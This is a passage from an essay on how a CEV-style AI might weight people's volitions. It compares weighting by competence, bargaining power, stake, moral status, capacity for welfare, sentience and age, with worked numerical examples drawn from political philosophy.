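Thomas Mulligan defends a relative of this scheme in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-First Century* (2018), which would give as many people as possible a vote and weight the votes by competence. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush had worked out the best weights for a simple case in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Suppose that one of two options is correct, that neither is more likely to be correct beforehand, and that each voter independently has a probability *p* of choosing correctly. The group is most likely to be right if each vote has a weight proportional to

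ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A voter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets about 0.41, so the first should outweigh five voters like the second. Giving them equal votes would discard useful information about their accuracy.

David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) gives a common reply to such schemes, which is that knowing better than the rest of us does not by itself entitle someone to rule us. Yudkowsky raised a similar objection when Samantha Atkins suggested that a rare individual's vision might be a better goal than the collective's. He answered that weighting volitions by wisdom and kindness "smacks of disenfranchisement".

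His better reply is that extrapolation makes such weights unnecessary. If the wisest people alive are not wise enough to decide humanity's future, the AI will have to extrapolate them further, and it could do the same for everyone. The formula gives this some support, because if extrapolation raised both voters to 99%, each would get the same weight of about 4.60. Jason Brennan, who is sceptical of equal votes, discusses a similar scheme in *Against Democracy* (2016). Citizens state their preferences, answer a factual quiz and give their demographic details, and statisticians estimate what the same public would want if it were well informed. The estimate corrects for what an uninformed person doesn't know, but her demographic group still counts in proportion to its share of the population.

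Someone must also decide who is wise. Yudkowsky points out that the AI cannot ask people how they would define wisdom if they were wiser, because it needs a definition before it can make them wiser. It has to start from their present judgements and improve on them in steps. Letting people rate their own wisdom would be foolish, and builders who wrote in their own criteria would be taking over the world by proxy, as the al-Qaeda programmers would if they chose scholars they admired, which they presumably would.

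Cruelty is harder for extrapolation to correct than ignorance. Knowing more will not necessarily make a cruel person kind, and becoming the person he wishes to be won't help if he likes himself as he is. A designer who doubted that extrapolation would improve everyone might prefer to start with people who already seem decent, but she would have to find them. Nobel laureates in the sciences are an obvious group to consider, but their prizes reward discoveries rather than decency, and extrapolation should supply greater intelligence anyway. A small group with similar educations could also share a moral blind spot that a larger population would correct. The case for giving wiser people more weight is therefore weak if extrapolation works. The case for giving kinder people more weight is better, but limiting what cruel people can do to others would address the danger more directly and would not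 require anyone to grade all of humanity.

### The five claimants and weight by power

The most serious objection to equal weight is that it may work poorly as a peace settlement. The comment on the Arbital article that raises this objection sets Alice's equal weights against four rival proposals. Carol's proposal, to weight people by their present influence, is the most awkward for Yudkowsky. The commenter argues that if the purpose of being considerate is to get people to cooperate, the natural rule is to give each person enough influence that she has no incentive to break the agreement. Equal weight would instead drastically reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, who are the people best placed to build a different AI or prevent anyone from building this one.

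John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) offers a way to make Carol's proposal precise. For two people, it selects the agreement that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

where each *u* is a person's utility under the agreement and each *d* is her utility if they fail to agree. With more people, the product has more terms. Multiplying someone's utilities by ten multiplies the whole product by ten and leaves the choice unchanged, so this solution does not need a common scale. Nash's formula treats the parties alike, but someone who would do well without an agreement has to do better still with one.

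Suppose ten people, one of whom is building the AI, are dividing control over 100 units of resources, and each values resources in proportion to their amount. If they fail to agree, the builder has a 32% chance of getting everything, each of the others has a 2% chance, and there is a 50% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. Without an agreement, then, the builder can expect 32 units and each of the others 2. An agreement avoids the disaster and so adds 50 expected units, which Nash's solution divides equally among the ten. The builder gets 37 and the others get 7 each. The other nine would prefer an equal division of all 100 units, but the builder would refuse it because 10 units is less than the 32 they can expect without an agreement.

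This would weight people by power, whereas weighting by contribution would reward them for what they had done towards building the AI, regardless of what damage they could now do. Weighting by contribution has more moral appeal, since people can deserve something for their effort, but it is unclear why they should deserve a larger say over other people's futures. Arbital weights people by contribution only in a yes-or-no check by contributors on the result, not in the CEV of all humanity.

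The author replied to the comment by adding sections to the article on that check and on why the AI should extrapolate everyone, but doubted that the commenter would be satisfied. Neither section explains why someone with a great deal of power should accept an equal share. There are better replies, though none is complete.

One is that the builder may not value resources in proportion to their amount. If a tenth of everything would give her 90% of the satisfaction she could get from all of it, equal division is worth 0.9 to her and a fight only 0.32. Hopes about an abundant universe rest on this, and the commenter accepts it for people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people care about what happens elsewhere. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy beings and someone who wants to leave it untouched will disagree about the last galaxy as much as about the first. Idealists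 may therefore be harder to satisfy with equal shares than selfish people.

Another reply is that weighting people by power rewards them for becoming more dangerous. Suppose the builder raises her chance of winning a fight to 40%, while each other person's chance falls to 1% and the chance of disaster rises to 51%. Nash's solution now gives her 45.1 units and the others 6.1 each. She has gained 8.1 units by making the world slightly less safe. If people expect future weights to follow power, everyone who could gain more power has a reason to race for it before the agreement. Equal weights would remove that reward if people believed the powerful would accept them.

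They might have to accept them, because power of this kind depends on other people. The builder's 32% holds only if her staff keep working, her suppliers keep delivering and her government leaves her alone. If enough of them refused to help with anything except an equally weighted AI, and her chance of winning fell below 10%, she would prefer the equal division even if she valued every unit the same. People are more likely to organise around a rule they can check and state in a sentence than around a long negotiated table of weights. Equal weights are easy to agree on, which helps people with little power to act together.

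Existing institutions give only modest grounds for optimism that powerful people would accept equal weight. Many countries have accepted one person, one vote for their own elections. Between countries, equal voting is mostly found where less is at stake. Every member state has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, whose resolutions are mostly not binding. In the Security Council, which can issue binding decisions, five states have a veto. Votes in the International Monetary Fund largely follow each country's financial quota. A CEV would decide far more than any of these bodies, so powerful people would have even more reason to hold out for special terms.

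## Weight by stake

People who have no power to stop the project may still ask for more weight because they have more to lose from it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), build a theory of democracy on this idea. Their rule is that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." A person's stake is how much better or worse her life can go depending on the decision.

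Suppose ten people are deciding whether to build a dam. It would make electricity slightly cheaper for seven of them, who each gain 1, and flood the homes of the other three, who each lose 10. If everybody has one vote, the dam wins by 7 to 3. If each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake, it loses by 30 to 7.

People often defend equal votes as showing everyone equal respect. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that this works only when stakes are roughly equal, as they think they are in a national election. In the dam case, equal votes let seven people with little to lose decide whether three others keep their homes. They also appeal to autonomy. If a decision affects only you, such as what to believe, you should make it alone, and if it affects several people, those with the most at stake should have the most control. This is why a village should run its own affairs. Unlike Mill's scheme,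 which gives the educated extra votes, theirs gives nobody extra votes for being wise.

Many democratic theorists hold a weaker view, the all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), endorses it even though it may imply that everybody in the world should have a vote. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, adds that people's influence should depend on how much the decision affects them. One of his examples is Barsebäck, a Swedish nuclear power plant just across the water from Copenhagen. Swedes controlled the choice of site through their parliament and Danes had hardly any say, although a serious accident would arguably have hurt Danes most. A CEV would affect everyone alive, so the all-affected principle supports including everyone but gives no guidance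 on how to weight them, which requires comparing their stakes.

### How stakes enter the sum

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a simple theorem about votes weighted by stake. Let *I*(*x*) measure how well a person's interests fare under option *x*. In a vote between *x* and *y*, she gets

weight = |*f*(*I*(*x*)) − *f*(*I*(*y*))|

where *f* is a function that can make gains to badly-off people count for more. If everyone votes for whatever serves her own interests, the winner is always the option with the higher total of *f*(*I*). The supporters' weights add up to everything they stand to gain, and the opponents' weights add up to everything they stand to lose.

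Weighting by stake need not mean weighting by wealth, because the choice of *f* affects how much influence rich people get. Suppose we scored people's interests by the logarithm of their wealth. A billionaire who might lose a million dollars would have a stake of about 0.001. Someone who might lose 1,000 of her 2,000 dollars would have a stake of about 0.69, nearly 700 times as large. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby 2020) also supports weighting votes by stake and denies that more money always means a larger stake.

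Weighting by stake can also break a cycle in which each of three options loses to another by majority vote. The table gives three people the same circular rankings as before, but adds how well each option serves each person's interests.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Person 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 4 | 6 |

When votes are weighted by stake, A beats B by 10 to 3, C beats B by 4 to 2, and A beats C by 10 to 5, so A wins. Person 1 has a weight of 9 between A and B, but only 1 between B and C. Brighouse and Fleurbaey insist on working out stakes separately for each pair of options, because a single average would misstate her stake in every pair.

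This also answers an objection from the political theorist David Miller. Suppose one policy would harm a group and another would not affect it. Miller argues that we cannot tell whether the decision affects the group until we know which policy will win. Arrhenius replies that a group's stake is the difference between how it would fare under each option. If the group gets −10 under one policy and 0 under the other, it has 10 at stake whichever wins.

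Under this scheme, people still have to vote, because a stake measures the size of someone's interest but not which option she favours. An AI that had extrapolated everyone would know both. If its utilities measured people's interests on a common scale, a sum with equal weights would already score the dam at 7 − 30 = −23. Multiplying each person's utility by her stake would count the stake twice and change the score to 7 − 300 = −293. Separate weights for stake are useful only if the rule otherwise ignores stakes, as a headcount does. Range normalisation also ignores them if the only options are building the dam and not building it, because it sets everyone's gap between the two at 1, and the dam again wins by 7 to 3. In a CEV, then, the argument for weighting by stake is largely about which scale to use.

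In a rival proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, each person would get the same total influence to divide among the decisions that affect her, as in Bostrom's parliament. Angell and Huseby object that this equalises power for its own sake, even when some people have far more at stake across all their decisions than others. The proposal would suit an AI that put many separate questions to people. But if there is only one decision, each person puts all her influence into it, and the proposal reduces to equal weight.

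### Years left to live

When a decision will shape everything that happens afterwards, people's stakes differ most obviously in how long they will live with it. This is one argument for giving young people more votes. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *One Future, One Vote* describes a scheme in which everyone born in the same year has the same weight, set by that year's average remaining life expectancy. Using the average matters because women tend to live longer than men, and white Americans longer than black Americans. If weights followed each group's own life expectancy, people whose lives are already shortened by poverty would also lose influence.

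*Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?* (2024) argues that anyone who accepts the all-affected principle has reason to let votes vary with how much a decision affects people, and so with age. Gosseries (2022), in *Should Old Age Votes be Granted Less Weight?*, examines two arguments for giving older people's votes less weight and finds neither conclusive. Age is a crude measure of stake, since a cut in pensions next year may matter much more to someone of 75 than to someone of 25.

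One defence of age weights in ordinary elections fails for a single decision such as a CEV. The defence is that the weights even out over a lifetime, since people who have less weight when old had more when young. But someone who is 70 when the CEV runs never had the greater weight at 20.

A very capable AI might also change how long people live. At current life expectancies, a 20-year-old might have 60 years left and a 70-year-old 15, which would give the younger person four times the weight. If the AI allowed both to live to 1,000, they would have 980 and 930 years left, and the younger person's weight would be only about 5% larger.

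The older person can even have the larger stake. Suppose the AI has to choose between introducing this treatment now or in 30 years. The 20-year-old will probably live to receive it either way. The 70-year-old will probably die during the delay, so she has about 915 years at stake. An AI that took its weights from today's life tables would give her a quarter of the younger person's influence over this choice, even though she has much more to lose. Remaining years of life cannot serve as a fixed weight if they depend on what the AI decides.

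### Caring a lot and having a lot at stake

A stake is different from a strong preference. Suppose the dam would flood Ida's home. She would rather keep it, but she rarely feels strongly about anything. Owen lives far away but has wanted the dam since boyhood because he sees it as a monument to engineering. If we weight them by strength of preference, at 2 for Ida and 8 for Owen, the dam is built, but if we weight them by stake, at 10 for Ida and 1 for Owen, it isn't. Brighouse and Fleurbaey favor weighting by stake, because they don't think feeling strongly about an issue is enough to entitle someone to more power over it.

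Extrapolation would help Ida if she were resigned only because people had always taught her that her interests came last. She might stop believing this if she thought for longer. But she might simply be placid, in which case an AI that added up the strength of considered preferences would still favour Owen.

People can also have strong wishes about how others live. Arrhenius imagines someone so disgusted by what a neighbour reads, or does in the bedroom, that his wellbeing suffers. Arrhenius still thinks this person should have no power over such things. Suppose a couple each have 10 at stake in their private life, and 30 neighbours would each lose 1 from knowing about it. If disgust counts as a stake, the neighbours win by 30 to 20. A measure of stake therefore has to leave out some real effects on wellbeing. Angell and Huseby assume a moral filter that excludes offensive interests, such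 as an interest in harming others, but they do not argue for it.

Weighting by stake can also be awkward when the interests involved are inoffensive. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who all want to marry the same woman. Her choice may affect each of them enormously, but they should obviously not get a vote on it. Arrhenius would handle this within the all-affected principle by giving her a veto. Carens (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Immigration*, thinks the principle works best once we know which options are morally permissible. If he is right, we have to decide what nobody may do to anyone else before we weight people by stake.

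Wishes about distant events raise a different problem. Suppose someone wants a remote galaxy left untouched, although she will never visit it or learn what happened to it. If her stake covers only how her own life goes, she has almost none in the galaxy's future. But if every wish creates a stake, the people with the grandest plans for the universe will get the most influence, and those who want a quiet life the least. The narrower definition of a stake seems better, with some allowance for people who have built their lives around a project. The woman can still use whatever weight she has to protect the galaxy.

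But letting people use their weight for others can backfire. Suppose two of the three people who would lose their homes decide on reflection to support the dam for the sake of the other seven. Their weights now count in its favour, so it wins by 27 to 10, and the third person loses her home because of their generosity. The dam still does 23 more harm than good. Brighouse and Fleurbaey expect votes for the common good to strengthen the better options on the whole, but here they strengthen the worse one. A safer rule would let the two generous people give up their own claims without adding them to the other side. The dam would then lose by 10 to 7.

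### Measuring stakes without assuming the answer

All these judgements depend on some view of what is good for people. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept this, and argue that stakes should come from a general theory of justice, because measuring them any other way would sometimes lead to unjust results. To set the weights in a CEV by stake, the AI needs an account of what makes a life go well. That account was supposed to come from people's combined volitions, which the AI cannot combine without weights. If the programmers supply the account themselves, they are again writing their own moral views into the AI. Baum finds a similar circle in the claim that consulting many people gives better results than consulting one, since the standard for "better" cannot come from the same consultation.

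The political theorist Frederick Whelan raised a related objection to the all-affected principle. Before people can vote, they must decide whom the issue affects, and if they vote on that too, they must first decide who takes part in that vote, and so on without end. Arrhenius replies that the right account of who is affected is a matter for investigation and doesn't require a vote. This is a fair reply for a philosopher describing an ideal, but it is less help to a programmer, who has to choose an account now and may get it wrong.

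Angell and Huseby object that basing stakes on one theory of justice deprives people of a say over which theory to adopt. They also object that this approach would give a slightly disadvantaged person who is barely affected by a decision a larger stake than a well-off person whose whole life depends on it. The second objection seems to misread the proposal, because a person's weight in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula depends on how much her situation changes. Someone who is barely affected will usually have little weight, even if she is badly off. The first objection is stronger, and it applies to any designer who picks a theory of justice for everyone else.

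The AI could avoid much of the circularity by relying on each person's own considered view of her life. It extrapolates people individually before combining the results, so it could estimate how well Ida would think her life went in each future before it has humanity's collective answer. But it would still have to compare Ida's loss with other people's gains, which brings back the problem of choosing a scale.

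Designers could instead measure stakes by things that nearly everyone needs, such as survival, food and shelter. Arrhenius mentions two more elaborate measures. Rawls's primary goods are things like rights and income that help people whatever else they want, and Sen's capabilities are what a person is actually able to do and be. A short list of basic needs would work well if one option would kill some people and merely inconvenience others. It would be useless for choosing between futures in which everyone's basic needs are met, because everyone's stake would then be zero. The list is also only roughly neutral, because it leaves out what matters most to a monk who would gladly die for his faith.

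Equal weight is a natural default when nobody can tell whose stake is larger, since weights proportional to expected stakes are equal if the designers expect everyone's stake to be about the same. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept equal votes on the broad questions of national politics because they think citizens' stakes in them are comparable, and a CEV would settle broader questions still, with everyone's whole future depending on the answer. The designers could keep equal weights except where an option threatened some people's survival or basic needs, because those differences in stake are large and fairly easy to recognise. They would then not need to build in a full theory of the good life, but the rule would miss some real losses. For example, if Ida lost the valley where she grew up and the AI could give her a comfortable new house, the rule would ignore what losing the valley meant to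 her.

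## Weight by moral status or capacity for welfare

A person's stake depends on what a particular decision could do to her. Some people would weight individuals unequally based on something more lasting, the kind of being each one is. They may mean weighting by moral status, which is how much an individual's interests matter for her own sake, or by capacity for welfare, which is how large those interests can be, measured as the range between the worst and best life, or moment, she could have.

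Moral status and capacity for welfare are easy to confuse because either can explain why we should help one being before another. Suppose you can save a woman or a rabbit from drowning. You might save the woman because a woman's interests count for more than a rabbit's, which is a claim about status. Or you might save her because she would lose decades of friendships and plans, while the rabbit would lose much less. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the second reason is compatible with the woman and the rabbit having the same status.

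If an option improves an individual's welfare by *b*, and her moral status is *s*, we can write the moral importance of the improvement as *s* × *b*. Her capacity for welfare limits how large *b* can be.

### Equal consideration, degrees and thresholds

Peter Singer holds in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that equal interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. A slap that barely hurts a horse may hurt a baby a great deal, so slapping the baby is worse. But hitting the horse hard enough to cause it the same pain would be just as bad. On this view, *s* is the same for every being that can suffer, and only *b* varies.

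The philosopher Shelly Kagan calls this view unitarianism and rejects it in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*. He reasons that whatever features make a being matter, they come in degrees, so we should expect beings with more of them to count for more unless there is a special reason to think otherwise. People would then have a higher status than animals, and some animals a higher status than others. Kagan insists that this does not excuse how we treat animals, which he considers a moral horror. The review essay *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020) disputes two premises of the longer argument in his book: that moral standing ultimately rests on agency, and that unitarianism demands too much of us.

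In a review of Kagan's *How to Count Animals, more or less*, Sebo (2019) notes that anyone who accepts degrees of moral status must consider whether humans differ in status too. Ordinary adults differ in their psychological capacities, so on Kagan's view they should also differ slightly in status. Kagan finds this tolerable because the differences are trivial compared with the gap between a person and a fly, and we can justifiably ignore them in practice.

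That is reassuring when people make the decisions, but less so when an AI does. An AI that had modelled everyone's mind could distinguish a status of 1.001 from one of 0.999, and it would act on the difference in a close decision. Designers who accept Kagan's view would have to tell it to round each person's status. They could avoid this if status were constant across the normal range of human capacities, but Kagan doubts that this range is special.

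Other philosophers draw a line and treat everyone above it as equal. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, thinks this best describes ordinary morality, which treats killing any human being after birth as equally hard to justify but allows degrees of protection among animals. He would put the line at psychological capacities such as self-consciousness or acting for reasons. Any such line needs a defense. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* observes that most proposed properties come in degrees, so a theory must specify both which property matters and how much of it is enough.

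McMahan tests the idea of a single line by imagining "supra-persons", who surpass us psychologically by more than we surpass the most advanced animals. Suppose we may kill one innocent person only if that is the only way to save about a thousand others from murder. He finds it plausible that saving 900 supra-persons might be enough to justify killing one of us, and that killing one supra-person might require saving 2,000 of us. As exchange rates, these figures make a supra-person worth between 1.1 and 2 ordinary people, a small difference in status for such a large difference in ability.

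The philosopher Allen Buchanan replied that improving the capacities that make someone a person would improve the person without raising their moral status. McMahan suspects Buchanan is right about mere improvement, but thinks supra-persons might have entirely new capacities, such as directly experiencing other people's mental states. The idea that no being could ever rank above us seems to him "too congenial to be true".

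These views give designers little reason to depart from equal weights for ordinary living adults. Singer's view and the threshold view give such adults equal status, and Kagan's gives them very nearly equal status. Allegri (2021), in *Unitarianism or Hierarchical Approach for Moral Status?*, also thinks the dispute matters less in practice than it seems to. Status would change the weights much only if the extrapolation base included beings very unlike ordinary adults.

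### From lower status to a smaller voice

Even then, it takes a further argument to get from status to weight. Written out, it goes like this:

1. Some individuals have lower moral status than others.
2. If an individual has lower moral status, her interests matter less than equally large interests of others.
3. The less an individual's interests matter, the less weight the AI should give her volition.
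4. So the AI should give less weight to the volitions of individuals with lower moral status.

Unitarians reject the first premise. The second fits Kagan's view, but someone who accepts a threshold could resist it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, full moral status consists mainly in a very strong presumption against interfering with someone, for example by killing her or experimenting on her. A supra-person could have more of this protection than we do even if her headaches mattered no more than ours.

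The third premise is the weakest. A seven-year-old normally has full moral status, and adults may still overrule her about bedtime, so how much someone matters does not settle how much say she should have. A defender of the argument might answer that this shows only that high status doesn't guarantee a large say, and that low status could still reduce a being's say. But an individual's volition concerns much more than her own interests. Suppose Uma has half the status of everyone else and, on reflection, most wants an end to malaria. Halving her weight would do little to her own interests, but it would halve the weight of her wish on behalf of people whose status nobody disputes.

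The defender could restrict the third premise to wishes about the individual's own life. Uma's wishes about malaria would then get full weight, and her wish for a larger house would get half. This version is more plausible, because a wish about her own house is close to being an interest, and if we accept the second premise, her interests matter half as much. But it requires the AI to separate each person's wishes about her own life from her wishes about everything else, which will be difficult with parents, for example.

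Weighting by moral status also requires the programmers to decide in advance who has lower status. People have often denied full status to foreigners, women and racial minorities, and were often confident in doing so. If the programmers made a similar mistake, the people they downgraded would have less say in whether to correct it later. Equal weight is safer because it doesn't depend on the programmers being right about anyone's status. But this argument applies to individuals already in the extrapolation base, and does not show that every being with some status belongs there.

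### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

Capacity for welfare raises a different worry, which Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a utility monster that gains far more from any sacrifice than the people making it lose. An AI that maximised total welfare would have to give the monster everything. The size of its gains would be enough to require this, even if its moral status were no higher than ours.

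Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that future technology could produce super-beneficiaries, which are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing, and super-patients, which have superhuman moral status. They concentrate on super-beneficiaries because whether any being could have a higher moral status than ours is more controversial.

One way to create a super-beneficiary is to run a humanlike digital mind on faster hardware, which might let it fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Another is to build a mind that feels more intense pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that selection pressures favored making our pains stronger than our pleasures. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much, because starving takes weeks. An engineered mind could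 have pleasures as intense as our worst pains.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* also lists fast reproduction, since digital minds could soon outnumber us. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that this conflates one individual who outweighs others with a crowd that does so collectively. The objection is fair, and the difference matters for weights, because a limit on how much any individual can count would stop a utility monster from dominating but not a trillion copied minds with an ordinary share each.

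### One person against nine

Suppose the base contains ten people. Mona's welfare can range from 0 to 10, and the welfare of each of the other nine can range from 0 to 1. The AI can give Mona her best life and the others their worst, give the others their best and Mona her worst, or divide the benefits among all ten.

| | Mona's best | The others' best | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mona | 10 | 0 | 9.999 |
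| Each of the other nine | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total welfare | 10 | 9 | 18.099 |
| Sum with equal range | 1 | 9 | 9.1 |

If sharing is impossible, an AI that adds up welfare will give Mona everything, because her best life is worth 10 and the other nine people's best lives are worth 9 in total. Everyone has a nominal weight of 1, but Mona's capacity gives her more effective weight than the other nine combined. Giving her extra nominal weight for her capacity would count it twice, just as extra weight for stakes would count the stakes twice. Range normalisation removes the effect by making Mona's best life worth 1, the same as anyone else's, so the AI favours the other nine by 9 to 1.

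However, the equal scale can favor relieving the lesser pain. Suppose a single dose of painkiller could spare Mona pain amounting to 3 units of welfare, or 30% of her range, or spare someone else half a unit, or 50% of his. An AI using the equal scale would give him the dose. If Mona's greater capacity for welfare is real, her pain is six times as bad as his, and the AI ignores that difference.

Shulman and Bostrom also point out that such scales ignore how complex a mind is. A digital thermostat has a kind of preference about the temperature, so it might get the same weight as a person. A base of living humans would exclude thermostats, but if the base included every possible mind, designers would need some other way to keep simple systems from outweighing everyone else. They would probably turn to capacity or status.

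The choice of scale matters less when sharing is possible. Shulman and Bostrom imagine giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% of all resources and humans the remaining 0.01%. A utilitarian would find this about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because advanced technology would make even 0.01% an enormous amount. The last column of the table uses these percentages, and sharing ranks first on both scales. But sharing would not satisfy people whose wishes concern the whole universe.

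Nobody has shown that any living person resembles Mona. People differ in how intensely they feel, but we have no agreed way to measure the differences, so designers who gave extra weight to people with greater capacity would mostly be guessing. For living humans, the equal scale seems the safer choice, provided something else protects people from severe suffering.

### The actual person or the extrapolated one

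Designers who wanted to weight people by their capacity for welfare would have to decide which version of each person to measure. Suppose severe depression has narrowed a man's range of welfare to 3, when most people's is 10. If the AI measures him as he is, he will have less than a third of the influence most people have because he is ill.

The AI could instead measure the capacity for welfare that each person would have after extrapolation. But if it models everyone with the mind they would wish to have, their capacities may all become enormous and about equal, so capacity would no longer distinguish between people. And since extrapolation changes only the AI's models of people and not their brains, the AI would also be giving weight to joys that nobody will feel unless it decides to make them possible.

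McMahan's work suggests a middle course. He thinks that an individual has a weaker interest in a future benefit if she has little psychological connection to the future self who would enjoy it. He therefore sees no significant reason to enhance an animal's mind for the animal's own sake, because the more intelligent creature that resulted would have almost nothing in common with the original animal.

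He gives no formula, but an example shows how such a discount would work. Suppose the AI could expand both the depressed man's range and a typical person's to 1,000. If the added range counts at a tenth of its size, the man's weight is 3 + 99.7 = 102.7 and the other person's is 10 + 99 = 109, a difference of about 6%. If it counts at a thousandth, their weights are about 4 and 11, so the other person counts almost three times as much. The weights depend heavily on a discount that nobody knows how to set. Recovery from depression is an easier case because the man would still be himself afterwards, so there is little reason to discount the welfare he would regain.

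### Why reported intensity is a poor guide

Asking people how strongly they feel would not reliably avoid these problems, because people often adjust their wishes to what they can get. Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Amartya Sen, in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), worries about people who survive lasting deprivation by learning to take pleasure in small mercies. A girl who has never had any chance of going to school might rate her desire for it at 2 out of 10. Her rating would reflect what she has learned to expect, so it would be weak evidence of how much an education would improve her life.

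Expensive tastes cause the opposite error. In *What Is Equality? Part 1: Equality of Welfare* (1981), Ronald Dworkin imagines Louis, who deliberately cultivates refined tastes and then needs more money than other people to be equally satisfied. Suppose Louis and a neighbour both rate beer at 8 and champagne at 10, so either would gain 2 from having champagne instead. Louis then trains his palate until he rates beer at only 1, which raises his gain from champagne to 9. If there is one bottle of champagne, an AI that goes by intensity of preference will give it to Louis because he made himself harder to please.

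Extrapolation would probably help the girl more than it would correct for Louis's expensive tastes. If she knew what education could do for her, she might want it badly. Louis already knows what he is doing and may still endorse his tastes on reflection. Dworkin would give people equal resources and let them satisfy their tastes from their own share, so Louis can have his champagne if he gives up something else. An equal share of influence works in much the same way.

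If the base includes digital minds, their makers can choose what those minds want. Shulman and Bostrom mention minds designed to want nothing more than for someone to press a particular red button. A maker could just as easily give a mind a wish that takes many resources to satisfy and have it report that the wish is overwhelming. The strength of the report would then give the AI better evidence of the maker's aims than of the mind's capacity for welfare.

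### Extrapolating every sentient being

Adrià Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* is the fullest attempt to tie the extrapolation base to moral status. His Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition would extrapolate the volition of every being that can have good or bad experiences, including animals and any sentient digital minds. He argues that we should include a being if there is a non-negligible chance that it is sentient. Future beings would join the base when they came into existence.

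Moret compares ordinary CEV with a version that extrapolates only men, or only the head of the company that builds the AI. Everyone else would then depend on how much those people cared about them. Under ordinary CEV, animals would be in this position, and he thinks their prospects are worse than those of the excluded humans because people tend to care less about beings unlike themselves. He cites factory farming as evidence. He most fears suffering on an astronomical scale, for instance if humans spread wild animals to other planets or ran vast numbers of simulations containing minds that suffer.

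Yudkowsky replies in the Arbital article that people who care about animals can use their own influence to protect them, so the animals don't need a vote. He also imagines extrapolated animals outvoting humanity and choosing to become "God-Emperors" who rule over other, suffering animals.

Moret answers that the victims in such a world would be in the extrapolation base too, and that few desires are stronger than the desire to escape extreme suffering. He also finds a tension in Yudkowsky's position. If keeping animals out is important, including them must change what the AI does, so leaving their protection to humans cannot be expected to serve them equally well. This is a good point, but it doesn't show that the change would be an improvement.

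Both sides' predictions depend on weights, and Moret gives no rule for setting them. He wants the AI to take every sentient being's interests into account "adequately", which could mean equal shares or shares that depend on moral status or capacity for welfare. He also doesn't say whether a creature with a 1% chance of being sentient should get a full share or a hundredth of one.

Suppose 900 out of 1,000 people would each gain 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, from a form of entertainment that tortures a million animals. The other 100 people oppose it at the maximum strength of 1 each. The entertainment wins by 180 to 100, so Yudkowsky's reply fails in this case. If the gains from cruelty were as small as he expects, say 0.01 each, the opponents would win by 100 to 9.

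If the million animals are added to the base, each with everything to lose, a weight of 0.0001 each adds 100 to the opposition, which then wins by 200 to 180. The animals have about 9% of the total weight. With a weight of 1 each they would also win, but they would have 99.9% of the weight on every other question too, and the future would depend on what the extrapolated animals wanted. Moret's aim of preventing extreme suffering therefore needs only a small weight for each animal in this case. The weight needed would vary with the number of animals and with how much people stood to gain from hurting them.

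Moret is unsure that anyone should try to implement his proposal. An AI that valued digital minds but misjudged their suffering might create huge numbers of miserable ones. Pressing for the proposal against people who strongly prefer ordinary CEV might also provoke a backlash that left animals worse off. As a more modest step, designers could count only an animal's wish not to suffer, which takes little extrapolation to discover.

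## Children

Hardly anyone doubts that children matter as much as adults, and most children will live with the AI's actions for longer than adults will. Baum estimates that about a quarter of humanity is under 15, which would be roughly two billion people today. Children are difficult to include because the considered wishes a young child will have as an adult do not exist yet and could turn out in many different ways.

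### Infants and the collective procedure

Yudkowsky uses infants to argue that the AI should combine people's volitions rather than give each individual whatever that individual would want on reflection. The individual procedure would prevent a majority from overruling anyone, but an infant's own mind holds no aim of becoming an adult. An AI that started only from her mind might make her enormously capable while leaving her with an infant's wants. She would lack the moral and social complexity to want anyone to rescue her. Her parents' horror would not count either, because the procedure ignores everything outside her unless her own volition points to it.

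If the AI combines everyone's volitions, adults' wish that infants grow up can settle the matter. Yudkowsky suggests that humanity might agree on a range of acceptable starting minds and require anyone outside it to grow into it first. For example, a six-year-old would have to become an eighteen-year-old before deciding how to develop further.

He is not sure this is right. People in the thirty-second century might see nothing wrong with letting infants go their own way. But he thinks this uncertainty also favours starting with a collective procedure, because it could later be replaced by an individual one, but not the reverse. He calls this a "one-way hatch". If most extrapolated volitions favoured leaving every individual alone, infants included, the AI could switch. If the programmers began with an individual procedure, they would have to get the rules for how people may affect one another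 right the first time.

This is a good argument for combining volitions, but it doesn't show that infants should have a share in the combination, because the adults' volitions are what keep the infant on course. If the AI worked out the infant's share from her present mind alone, that share might even counteract the adults' volitions.

### Including people who have no power

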